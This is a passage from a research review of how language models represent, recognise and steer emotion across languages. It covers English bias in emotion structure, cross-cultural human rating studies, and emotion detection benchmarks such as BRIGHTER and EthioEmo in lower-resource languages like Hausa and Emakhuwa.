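Control over an emotion label does not guarantee control over the emotion in the text a model writes. Reichman and colleagues show three texts that the steered model rewrote but do not score them. In the only non-English example, the model changes a French sentence from "I knew that I was taking risks" to "I fear that I was taking risks". The new sentence expresses fear, but it no longer says the speaker knew about the danger, and its grammar is awkward. One example can't show how often either problem occurs.

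Steering text in one language with directions taken from another may also produce much smaller effects. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) took steering directions for different kinds of figurative language from one language and applied them to models writing in another. The average rate of the intended kind rose from 12.1 to 20.4 percent over 408 comparisons. The gains depended on both the source and the target language, and a language that benefited from steering was not necessarily a good source of directions for others.

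An improvement of about eight points on figurative language doesn't predict the result for emotion, which is a different task. Wu and colleagues steered the emotion of written answers, but they used English vectors on English questions, so they did not test transfer between languages. Laurent and colleagues come closer by steering what models write in 11 languages, although only towards positive or negative sentiment.

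## Whether the shared structure is an English one

When a vector built from English examples changes how a model labels Spanish or Russian sentences, the model must use some shared structure for all three languages. That structure could be a way of organising emotions that speakers of all three languages have in common, or an English way that the model learned from mostly English text and applies to every language.

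English can also enter through the research methods. Reichman and colleagues built their reference layout from English rewrites, and Xue and colleagues asked for English emotion labels even when the sentence was German. Wu and colleagues used the same 26 emotion categories in English and Chinese. Their introduction mentions "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for the feeling of solitude in the woods, as an emotion that is hard to translate, but a fixed list of categories leaves out such emotions.

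*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) lists as a limitation that its emotion words, texts and human ratings are all English. The ratings, which Sofroniew and colleagues also used, come from 300 people who rated 151 emotion terms in the 1970s. A high correlation with "human" valence in these studies therefore means agreement with those 300 people.

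### How a translated lexicon carries English ratings

Saif Mohammad's 2018 NRC-VAD lexicon gives human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for about 20,000 English words. It also comes in more than 100 other languages, but *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes those versions as automatic translations of the English words. *Zero-shot Sentiment Analysis in Low-Resource Languages Using a Multilingual Sentiment Lexicon* (2024) added 15 more languages by looking up translations of each English word and giving each translation the English word's valence.

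Translating an English emotion lexicon can give a word the wrong arousal rating even when its valence is right. For example, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, give 沮丧 as the direct Chinese translation of "frustrated". Suppose English speakers rate "frustrated" at 0.2 for valence and 0.7 for arousal, on scales from 0 to 1. The translated lexicon would list 沮丧 with the same ratings, although no Chinese speaker had rated it. But 沮丧 is closer to "dejected", a low-energy state, so Chinese speakers might rate it at 0.2 for valence and only 0.3 for arousal.

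Translation can also give different emotions the same word. When Havaldar and colleagues machine-translated 271 English emotion words, they got only 247 different words in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and 210 in Chinese.

*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used the translated lexicon to compare posts on Twitter and Weibo. It treats the identical scores as an advantage, because two separately rated lexicons could differ just because the raters used the scales differently. The paper also cites the lexicon creators' claim that most emotional ratings are stable across languages, but the translated lexicon can't be used to test that claim because translated words were given the same scores.

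Laurent and colleagues derived their sentiment vectors from NRC-VAD word lists in several languages, including Hausa. Using translated words is probably only a small problem for their purpose, because a good translation of "wonderful" is likely to be positive in any language. But their results can't show that Hausa speakers would give the same ratings as English speakers.

### What emotion words have in common across language families

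*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) tested whether emotion words that dictionaries treat as equivalent have the same meaning. The study covered 2,474 spoken languages from 20 families and used colexification, in which a language has one word for two concepts. Persian has one word for grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one word for grief and anxiety. Languages often use one word for concepts that their speakers find similar, so Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and speakers of the Dargwa dialect may think of it as closer to anxiety.

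Jackson and colleagues built a network of 24 emotion concepts for each language family. Two concepts had a stronger link when more languages in the family used one word for both. They then divided each network into clusters and compared the clusters between families, using a score that is 1 when the groupings are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

The average score was 0.09, or 0.22 when they kept only the comparisons whose similarity was clearly above chance. Colour concepts, analysed in the same way, averaged 0.35 and 0.41. The method alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low agreement on emotions, although emotion words may be harder than colour words for dictionaries to define consistently.

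The differences often involve emotions that English speakers would consider close. Anxiety is closely linked to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but more closely to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. Geographically closer families tend to have more similar clusters, but the correlation between distance and similarity is modest (−0.26).

Jackson and colleagues also looked for what the families had in common. They asked 200 people online to rate the concepts on six dimensions, then tested how well those ratings predicted the clusters in each family. Removing valence from the statistical model worsened its fit by an average of 324 points, and removing activation (much the same as arousal) worsened it by 209. Removing any of the other four dimensions changed the fit by at most 36 points. Those four were approach or avoidance, certainty,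 dominance and sociality.

Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families in this analysis, and activation was in the other six. The valence pattern had exceptions, such as some Austronesian languages that have one word for both pity and love.

If nearly all language families separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, a model could learn a common valence axis without imposing English structure on other languages. The finer arrangement of emotions is a better test of whether the shared structure is English. Thai and Vietnamese belong to different families, so a model that placed anxiety in the same position in both might be missing a real difference between them, though individual languages don't always follow the pattern of their family.

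### How Korean and English speakers arrange emotions

Shared words are only indirect evidence of which emotions people find similar. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025) collected direct evidence by asking 839 native English speakers and 369 native Korean speakers to rate pairs of emotions from 0 (completely different) to 100 (very similar). There were 57 emotions, which make 1,596 pairs. Each English speaker rated 30 pairs and each Korean speaker rated 60.

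The two sets of average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72. Kwon and colleagues turned each set into a network by linking the most similar quarter of the pairs. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions formed separate clusters in both languages, but many of the connections within and between those clusters differed. Unhappiness was closest to active emotions such as anger and exasperation in Korean, and to despair, hopelessness and devastation in English.

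English speakers also rated guilt and shame as more similar than Korean speakers did. Korean speakers rated some pairs, such as happiness and regret, as moderately similar where English speakers rated them as dissimilar. The Korean network was more interconnected overall, which could reflect a real difference in how people think about emotions or a greater tendency to choose the middle of the scale.

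A correlation of 0.72 leaves 48 percent of the variation unshared, which Kwon and colleagues interpret as a sign of language-specific patterns. Some of it must be noise, since each pair received only about 16 ratings in English and 14 in Korean. But the study probably also misses some differences, because the researchers chose the emotions in English and then translated them, which left out emotions that have a name only in Korean. The translation was also difficult, and average agreement among the 25 translators was only 66.5 percent.

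Kwon and colleagues then gave the same task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in both languages. The table shows how closely each set of ratings correlates with those of the two groups of people.

| Source of ratings | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | – | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, English prompts | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean prompts | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English prompts | 0.93 | 0.72 |
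| Claude 3.5, Korean prompts | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Both models match English speakers better than they match Korean speakers, even when prompted in Korean. With English prompts, they match Korean speakers about as well as English speakers do. Korean prompts bring them slightly closer to Korean speakers, so the models may have learned some of the Korean pattern.

Noisier Korean ratings could also explain part of the gap, since noise would lower every correlation with them. The English ratings can't be very noisy, because Claude's correlate with them at 0.93. Splitting the Korean participants in half and correlating the two halves' ratings would show how high a model's correlation with the Korean ratings could be. Without that check, the study is good evidence that the models capture the English pattern very well, but weaker evidence about how much of the Korean pattern they miss.

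### An early test inside the models

The Korean study covers only the answers models give. In an earlier study, from 2023, Havaldar and colleagues looked for English influence in a model's internal representations. They compared XLM-R, the multilingual encoder, with separate models for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each language, they put the 271 emotion words into phrases such as "I feel joy" and measured the distance from each emotion to all the others. They then correlated these distances between models and between languages.

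| | Match with English, separate models | Match with English, inside XLM-R | Match between separate model and XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Emotion representations in the other languages resemble English ones much more in XLM-R than in single-language models. The English representations change much less between the English-only model and XLM-R. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors other languages' representations of emotion to English.

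That conclusion depends on how well the separate models represent emotion. If the Japanese model represents it poorly, its layout would match neither English nor XLM-R, regardless of how Japanese speakers think about emotion. The models also have different training data, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with language. When Havaldar and colleagues measured distance by cosine instead, the reported correlations with English in the separate models became negative, ranging from −0.05 to −0.22. Human similarity ratings in each language would have been a more reliable standard.

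The researchers also tested pride and shame, because psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly, while people in Japan accept shame more readily. In XLM-R and a related model, pride was slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and shame slightly more unpleasant, as expected. The expected difference in the arousal of pride did not appear. GPT-3 did not consistently favor pride words in English or shame words in Japanese.

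In a user study, eight volunteers judged answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 19 questions about situations that people in different cultures might feel differently about. For Chinese and Japanese, they judged the answers less appropriate when the question was in that language than when it was in English with "You live in China" or "You live in Japan" added. When asked in Japanese, GPT-4 described confronting a friend at the friend's home as "a fun and exciting experience".

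### Whether newer models have the same problem

Models have changed a lot since 2023, but later studies also find that asking in a person's own language doesn't reliably make the answer fit that person's culture better. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in seven languages on everyday scenarios whose emotional meaning can vary by culture. White lanterns, for example, may suggest mourning in East Asia and calm or celebration elsewhere. The researchers translated each scenario into every language and asked at least five native speakers to choose one of 14 emotions.

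On the text-only scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with native speakers 62 percent of the time in English and 30 percent in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58 and 36 percent, and GPT-4o 54 and 43 percent. The amount of training text doesn't explain the low Japanese scores, because all three models did better in Swahili, which has much less of it. In a separate test on scenarios with images, Gemma 3 matched Japanese labels 30 percent of the time with Japanese prompts, 39 percent with Arabic prompts and 44 percent with English ones.

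Dai and colleagues suggest that the models may use English as an internal pivot. English prompts improved the models' match with Japanese labels, which we wouldn't expect if the models simply gave English speakers' emotions in every language. The result would make more sense if the models contained some information about Japanese emotions but could use it more easily in English.

The benchmark also makes differences between languages look larger than they usually are. Dai and colleagues built it only from scenarios for which three models had predicted different emotions in different languages, choosing the final set from about 7,000 of these. So the models change their answers with the language, but often not in the way that native speakers would. One could test whether a model's errors lean towards English by checking whether its wrong answers in Japanese match the labels that English speakers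 chose.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the models simply reproduce Western emotions. It uses a survey in which Latin Americans expressed emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans did the reverse. The researchers asked six models to answer as a member of each group, using Spanish for the Latin American roles.

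All six models favoured the connecting emotions in both roles, which is wrong for European Americans, a group well represented in the training data. Training that encourages models to be friendly could produce this pattern whichever culture they were imitating. Changing the Latin American prompts from Spanish to English improved every model's overall match with the survey.

English prompts can also make answers more intense in general. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models rated how much they would ideally like to feel different emotions. Psychologists have found that Western cultures tend to value excitement, and East Asian cultures calm. English prompts gave higher ratings than Chinese prompts for energetic pleasant emotions (4.52 against 4.12), but also for calm ones (4.93 against 4.72). Differences between prompt languages therefore do not always reflect cultural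 differences.

Models recognise some emotions better than others even when all the text is in English. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, gave six models descriptions of emotional events from people in 15 countries, all in English or English translation. The models' F1 scores were above 0.93 for joy but between 0.37 and 0.65 for disgust, and they often confused guilt with shame. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country made little difference to its overall accuracy.

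Events from China and Zambia were the hardest, and GPT-4o averaged 62 percent on them. The models did well on events from Malawi, which borders Zambia, so a bias towards Western experience may not fully explain the low scores. The quality of the translations or the amount of detail people gave may matter as much as culture.

### How far the replies go

The Chinese ratings in Wu and colleagues' study are better evidence against the objection than a translated lexicon, because they are ratings of the Chinese words themselves. But the regression model that predicted these ratings from the shared features was trained on Chinese ratings, so it could have learned to correct for an English bias in the features.

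The test of predicting Chinese ratings after training on English ones avoids this problem, but if English and Chinese speakers agree about most words, a model with a purely English view of emotion would still predict most Chinese ratings correctly. The words on which they disagree would be more informative. If English speakers rated a word at 0.7 and Chinese speakers rated it at 0.4, for instance, a prediction near 0.4 from the model's Chinese features would suggest that it had learned something specific to Chinese, and one near 0.7 would suggest that it hadn't. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are skewed toward the English ratings.

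The other reply is that human-written German plays and Hindi stories fit Reichman and colleagues' English layout. These texts are not translations of the English rewrites, so translation can't explain the fit.

But we would also expect a good fit to an English layout if the model applied an English structure to every language. Reichman and colleagues did not build a layout from Hindi text and test how well English fitted it, or compare either layout with the judgements of Hindi speakers. All six of their languages are also Indo-European, so the study could not detect the wide variation between language families that Jackson and colleagues found.

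### Three possibilities and how to tell them apart

The shared structure has at least three possible explanations. People everywhere might organise emotions in much the same way, and models might learn this structure from any language. Models might instead apply an English structure to every language. Or languages might share a broad division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions but differ in the details, which models might learn separately for each language. The table shows what each explanation predicts for English and Korean.

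| Explanation | What people's ratings would show | A mainly English model reading Korean | A mainly Korean model reading English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common human structure | Agreement even in the details | Matches both groups equally | Matches both groups equally |
| Structure of the main training language | Differences in the details | Details match English speakers | Details match Korean speakers |
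| Common valence, separate details | Agreement on valence, differences in the details | Details match Korean speakers | Details match English speakers |

Human evidence suggests that the detailed structure of emotion differs across languages. Valence is common to nearly all the language families that Jackson and colleagues studied, and arousal also matters widely, but the finer groupings vary a lot. It is uncertain whether models learn these finer differences. Answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggest that both models mostly follow English, with a small shift when the prompt is in Korean.

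Testing whether a model's shared structure is English would require emotions that have similar valence but different neighbours in the two languages. Unhappiness is a good example. Suppose English speakers' ratings put it 2 units from despair and 5 from anger, while Korean speakers' ratings put it 5 from despair and 2 from anger. If the model's hidden states for text originally written in Korean give distances close to 2 and 5, the model is using the English arrangement, whereas distances close to 5 and 2 mean it has learned the Korean one. A valence axis would look almost the same in both cases, because all three emotions are unpleasant.

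A real test would need many such emotions, a way to remove the effects of valence and arousal from the distances, and enough ratings to be sure that the differences between speakers aren't noise. Kwon and colleagues plan to study models trained mainly on Korean and other languages, which would help show whether the English pattern comes from the training data. If a mainly Korean model also matched English speakers better, noisy Korean ratings or a flaw in the task would become more likely explanations.

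In lower-resource languages, a mismatch between the model and native speakers is harder to interpret, because the model may not understand the text well enough. If a model's distances for Hausa text differ from Hausa speakers' ratings, that alone doesn't show that the model is using an English structure. The errors would also have to lean towards English speakers' ratings more than random errors would. Researchers would need to collect the Hausa ratings from Hausa speakers, because a lexicon translated from English would only repeat the English ratings.

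## How well models recognize emotion in lower-resource languages

Comparing a model's emotion layout in Hausa with Hausa speakers' ratings makes sense only if the model can tell an angry Hausa text from a sad one. Before 2025, researchers could rarely check this for lower-resource languages because few had emotion data labeled by fluent speakers.

Early studies suggested that emotion recognition might be only slightly worse in lower-resource languages. In *XLM-EMO*, Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022) combined existing emotion datasets in 19 languages to train a multilingual classifier. They called its performance "competitive" in languages missing from its training data and expected it to be useful for low-resource ones. *Using Emotion Embeddings to Transfer Knowledge Between Emotions, Languages, and Annotation Formats* (2022) concluded that multilingual models transfer emotion knowledge "sufficiently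 well".

In *How Language-Dependent is Emotion Detection?*, De Bruyne, Singh and colleagues (2022) measured how well the multilingual encoder mBERT could identify a text's language before and after they fine-tuned it for emotion detection, and how well the emotion classifier transferred between languages. They found that emotion detection depended on language-specific information for languages with very different structures.

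### BRIGHTER and SemEval-2025 Task 11

Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) released *BRIGHTER*, a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, labeled by fluent speakers. They consider 15 to 17 of the languages low-resource. They point out that XLM-EMO relied on translated text for more than ten of its languages, and that translations may not capture how speakers of those languages express emotion.

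*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that largely the same team ran on this data. The competition added Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, for a total of 32 languages. Xue and colleagues took the sentences for their function-vector tests from this competition.

The researchers used whatever sources of emotional writing they could find, so the kind of text differs by language. The English texts are personal stories from Reddit, the Spanish ones are YouTube comments, and the Yoruba ones are news. For Algerian Arabic, a native speaker translated a French novel. For Hindi and Marathi, annotators made up emotional sentences on set topics such as family.

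Annotators marked which of the six basic emotions they thought the speaker might have felt, and rated each from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating is above 0.5.

This rule requires more votes for an emotion when there are more annotators. If two of three annotators give anger a 1 and the third gives it a 0, the average is 0.67 and the text counts as angry. With five annotators, two 1s average only 0.4, so the text doesn't count as angry. Most of the African datasets had three annotators per text, while the English one had between five and 30.

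The competition had three tracks. In the main track, systems predicted which emotions were present in a text and could train on labelled texts in the same language. The cross-lingual track had the same task but allowed training data only from other languages.

Systems in the intensity track predicted how strong each emotion was, and their scores were the correlations between their predictions and the human ratings. The track covered only the 11 languages in which most texts had at least five annotators, so it excluded Swahili, Yoruba and many others. The best systems reached correlations of 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Hausa and 0.86 in Amharic, but only 0.65 in Algerian Arabic.

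### What macro-F1 measures

The other two tracks use macro-F1. For each emotion, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 40 of 100 texts express joy and 10 express fear. A model marks joy on 40 texts and is right about 32, so it has 8 false alarms and 8 misses, and its F1 for joy is 0.80. It marks fear on 4 texts and is right about 2, so it has 2 false alarms and 8 misses, and its F1 for fear is 0.29. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.54. The model's yes-or-no decision about fear is correct for 90 of the 100 texts, but its F1 for fear is low because it misses 8 of the 10 fearful texts.

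F1 also depends on how common an emotion is. A model that marked every text as joyful would score 0.57 for joy, while one that marked every text as fearful would score only 0.18 for fear. So the same macro-F1 can require more skill in one language than in another.

The organisers' majority baseline, which ignores a text's content, gives some idea of this difference. It scores 16 out of 100 in Emakhuwa, 18 in Swahili and 31 in Hausa. For English, the competition paper gives 37 in one table and 45 in another. The English average also leaves out disgust, which was too rare in the data to include and which Turdubaeva and Lee found especially hard for models to recognise.

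### Scores from English to Emakhuwa

The table lists seven languages roughly in order of how much text they have, ending with Emakhuwa, a Bantu language of northern Mozambique. The first column gives the best of five open models, including Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B. Muhammad and colleagues prompted each model with eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The second column gives the best of five multilingual encoders they fine-tuned on each language. The last two columns give the best competition systems with and without training data in the language.

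| Language | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best competition system | Best system without data in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6 | 70.8 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Spanish | 73.3 | 77.4 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Hindi | 79.7 | 85.5 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Swahili | 33.3 | 27.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| Hausa | 51.9 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 70.9 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 32.6 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| Emakhuwa | 20.4 | 21.1 | 32.5 | 21.0 |

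Scores for Emakhuwa are 45 points lower than for English with prompting and 50 points lower in the main competition. The best prompted model scores only about four points above the majority baseline in Emakhuwa, so it may recognise very little emotion in the language.

The gap between English and Hausa narrows from 14 points with prompting to 7 with the stronger systems in the competition, while the gap between English and Yoruba stays at 36 to 38 points.

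Several languages do not fit a simple ranking by resources. Hindi scores higher than English in every column, and the best systems also score higher in Marathi (88.4) and Tatar (84.6) than in English. Hausa scores slightly higher than German (74.0) and much higher than Swedish (62.6). Swahili scores far below Hausa, although more text is available in Swahili.

A team called Pai had the best system in 20 of the 28 languages in the main track. Its system combined the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and fine-tuned two of them. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues, September 2026) covers nine of the BRIGHTER languages but still uses two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

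### Training data in the same language or in others

Muhammad and colleagues also trained the encoders without any text in the language they were testing. They usually trained on the other languages in its family. Tatar had no relatives in the collection, so they used Russian and Ukrainian instead. These are the scores for one of the encoders, LaBSE:

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on other languages |
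|---|---|---|
| English | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| German | 55.0 | 42.5 |
| Tatar | 57.7 | 60.7 |
| Hausa | 58.5 | 38.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 50.6 | 30.4 |
| Yoruba | 32.6 | 11.6 |
| Emakhuwa | 21.1 | 9.7 |

Training on labelled texts in the target language usually helps a lot, but it helps English more than any of the African languages here. The drop in performance without such texts is therefore not specific to lower-resource languages. Texts from different languages also tend to differ in genre and in which emotions are common, so training on the target language also fits the encoder to the genre and emotion frequencies of the test set.

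The two columns don't isolate the effect of language either, because a whole language family supplies more training text than one language. In Hindi, the encoder XLM-R scores 70.0 after training on other languages but only 33.7 after training on Hindi. The researchers made only two passes through the training texts, which was probably too few for XLM-R to learn from about 2,500 Hindi sentences. Transfer to Marathi may look better than it is, because they translated some of the Marathi texts from the Hindi dataset.

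The competition systems, which mostly use larger models, depend less on data in the target language. Without that data, the best English score drops by less than three points and the best Hausa score by about four. The drop is larger for Yoruba (10 points), Emakhuwa (12) and Kinyarwanda (15, from 65.7 to 50.8).

These comparisons are rough because different teams often won the two tracks. Deepwave had the best cross-lingual score in Kinyarwanda but scored only 38.0 on the same language in the main track, where it could have used Kinyarwanda training data. Its two entries must have differed in more than the training data allowed.

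Related languages can still be a good source of training data. In Javanese, the organisers' baseline, an encoder trained only on related languages, scored 46.4 and beat the best cross-lingual entry they report (43.9). But related languages don't help if the encoder handles all of them poorly. Muhammad and colleagues found that transfer worked worst in the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Emakhuwa and Swahili. They attribute this to a shortage of data that remained even when they combined the languages.

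Shernazarov and colleagues compared how well language models recognized emotion before and after additional training. They first asked Qwen2.5-14B for three answers to each text and accepted an emotion if at least two answers included it. The average score over nine languages was 40.7. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on labelled texts from the seven of those languages that had training data. With the same voting method, the average score rose to 50.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 44.6 to 49.1.

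Most of the remaining gain came from using three different adapters and making the answers less random, which brought both models to about 53. Training helped most in the languages where the models had been weakest, but this pattern is based on only nine languages and was statistically significant only in Llama.

Before training, Qwen often missed emotion in the languages where it performed worst. It detected no emotion in about 97 percent of the Emakhuwa texts and 86 percent of the Zulu ones, although only about 46 percent of the Emakhuwa texts in BRIGHTER's test set are neutral.

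With the three adapters, Qwen's score rose from 2.0 to 19.2 in Emakhuwa and from 13.7 to 27.1 in Zulu. BRIGHTER has no Zulu training set, so the Zulu gain must come from training on other languages. The Emakhuwa score is only about three points above the competition's majority baseline. Training clearly made the model report emotions more often in Emakhuwa, but it is much less clear that the model learned to recognise them.

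Part of the initial failure may also come from the prompt. Shernazarov and colleagues used what they call a precision-prior decision policy, which presumably made the model more likely to leave out uncertain emotions. The model's hidden states may also represent an emotion that its answer omits. Training a linear probe on the Emakhuwa texts would help to test this.

Another way to obtain training data is to generate it. Borisov (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, generated 50,000 texts in each of 23 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Punjabi. The best encoder did well on artificial test texts. But Borisov checked the results against human labels only in English, Arabic and Spanish, so we still don't know how well the method works in Swahili.

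### Worked examples, English prompts and translation

Adding worked examples to the prompt takes less compute than training, but the gains are uneven. In Shernazarov and colleagues' tests, examples raised Qwen's average score from 44.1 to 44.2, while asking it to reason before answering raised the score to 48.5. On BRIGHTER's English texts, most models' scores improved with more examples but stopped rising after about four.

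Belay, Azime and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding*, studied the effect of examples in the target language more directly. They introduced EthioEmo, a collection of 23,321 tweets, comments and headlines in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Giving the models two examples in the same language as the text improved the scores of nearly all of them, but adding more examples did not always help.

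Belay and colleagues found the texts in EthioEmo by searching for emotion words, many of which they translated from an English lexicon. Native speakers checked the translations, but EthioEmo may still miss texts that express emotion in ways the English lexicon doesn't cover.

Muhammad and colleagues found that models generally recognized emotion better with English prompts than with prompts in the language of the text, especially in Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. They present this result only as a chart. One exception was Algerian Arabic, where Qwen did better with prompts in Modern Standard Arabic. Similarly, Dai and colleagues found that English prompts brought models' answers closer to Japanese speakers' labels.

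The wording of the prompt can also change the scores. Llama-3.3-70B scored 62.1, 66.3 and 63.2 on the same English texts with three English versions of the same question. Differences of a few points between languages could easily come from how well the prompt suits each language.

Translating the text into English has a larger effect on some models. The table below shows Belay and colleagues' results without worked examples, averaged over the four Ethiopian languages. The last column gives scores on a separate English dataset. All these scores are weighted F1, which counts common emotions more heavily, so they can't be compared with the BRIGHTER scores. In the example with joy and fear, weighted F1 would be 0.70 instead of 0.54.

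| Model | Original text | Translated into English | English dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0 | 46.1 | 66.7 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 27.1 | 43.2 | 65.7 |
| Aya-101 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3 | 51.6 | 71.0 |

Translating the text into English raises Llama's score by 20 points, closing about half of its gap with English. This suggests that Llama's difficulty with the original languages causes much of the gap. Translation errors, differences between the datasets and emotions that don't carry over into English could contribute to the rest.

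Aya-101, a model designed for 101 languages, gains nothing on average from translation, and its score in Tigrinya falls from 39.0 to 31.6. GPT-4o-mini's gain is easy to miss in the paper because the published average for the original texts includes English, while the average for the translated texts excludes it.

After fine-tuning, smaller models trained on more text in African languages did better than any of these. The best encoder in each Ethiopian language scored between 62 and 73, compared with 48 to 56 for GPT-4o-mini on translated text. *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025) added intensity ratings to EthioEmo and again found that encoders built for African languages beat open language models. But the encoders were fine-tuned on thousands of labelled texts from the same collection, so their higher scores don't show that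 they understand the languages better.

### Weaker models and harder tests

Raw scores reflect both how well a model knows a language and how hard the test is. The number of labelled texts explains little of the variation. For example, the best Tatar system reached 84.6 with 1,000 training texts available, while the best Swahili system reached 38.6 with 3,307.

Muhammad and colleagues suggest that Hindi, Marathi and Tatar are easier because most of their texts have a single emotion. About 77 percent of the Hindi test texts do, compared with 39 percent of the English ones. But 74 percent of the Igbo ones do too, and the best system for Igbo scores just 60.0. How the texts were produced may matter more, since emotion is probably easier to recognise in a Hindi sentence written specifically to express it than in a Reddit story or a headline.

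The Swahili test may well be hard for reasons other than resources. The best system scores 38.6 on Swahili but 65.7 on Kinyarwanda, which has less text available and whose dataset draws on the same kinds of sources. Half the Swahili test texts are neutral and only 4 percent have more than one emotion. Label frequencies alone can't explain the low score, though, because the Ukrainian set has almost the same mix and its best system scores 72.6.

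Swahili data also makes almost no difference in the competition, where the best score is 38.6 with it and 38.1 without it. If the systems were failing mainly because they knew too little Swahili, thousands of Swahili examples would probably have helped more. Ambiguous texts or inconsistent labels would explain the result better. All three models compared in Dai and colleagues' study also did better in Swahili than in Japanese.

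Annotator agreement could help settle this, but BRIGHTER measures reliability instead. It randomly splits each text's ratings into two halves, checks whether both halves give the same result, and repeats this 1,000 times. The halves match more than 60 percent of the time in every language. But reliability normally rises with the number of annotators, so a lower figure for Swahili than for English wouldn't necessarily mean that Swahili annotators disagreed more.

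EthioEmo reports annotator agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa is 0.66 in Oromo and between 0.50 and 0.57 in the other three languages. Oromo also has the highest encoder score, 72.6. Both results may be high because the Oromo annotators mostly chose one emotion per text, which makes agreement easier and the encoder's task simpler.

The comparison between Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese is the closest to a controlled one. The Emakhuwa texts in BRIGHTER are checked translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, which are mostly news headlines. The labels also seem to come from the Portuguese set, since the two sets have identical reliability scores and almost identical proportions of neutral texts. Both have majority baselines of about 16.

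| System | Mozambican Portuguese | Emakhuwa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.4 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 39.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.1 | 19.0 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder | 45.9 | 21.1 |
| Best competition system | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| Best system without data in the language | 55.5 | 21.0 |

Scores in Emakhuwa are about half as high for the prompted models and 22 points lower for the best competition systems, even though the content and labels are nearly the same. Genre, label frequency and dataset size can't explain this difference, so it is the best evidence in these datasets that models recognise emotion less well in a language that is rare in their training data.

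The best prompted score falls by 25 points between English and Mozambican Portuguese, and by another 20 between Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, so more than half of the gap between English and Emakhuwa is already present in Portuguese. Even a model that handles Portuguese well has difficulty with these headlines, perhaps because headlines often imply an emotion without expressing it. Some of the 25-point drop may come from the regional variety of Portuguese, since the best prompted model scores 51.6 on Brazilian social media posts.

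The remaining 20 points may not all reflect the models' knowledge of Emakhuwa. A translator can make an angry headline sound neutral, and Emakhuwa speakers might perceive a different emotion in an accurate translation than Portuguese speakers perceive in the original. If the Emakhuwa labels come from the Portuguese texts, a model could lose points for an answer that Emakhuwa speakers would accept. Having Emakhuwa speakers label the translations without seeing the Portuguese would show how often that happens.

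## Controlling sentiment in lower-resource languages

A model steered to write a cheerful paragraph in Hausa has to change its tone while still writing in Hausa. Laurent and colleagues tested this in 11 languages, three of them lower-resource, using vectors for positive and negative sentiment. They did not steer separate emotions, so their results are limited to something close to valence.

### From word lists to a steering vector

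Researchers usually build sentiment vectors from labelled sentences, which few languages have. Laurent and colleagues instead used words from the NRC-VAD lexicon, whose versions in other languages keep the English ratings. They treated words rated above 0.8 on its 0-to-1 valence scale as positive and words below 0.2 as negative, and discarded the rest.

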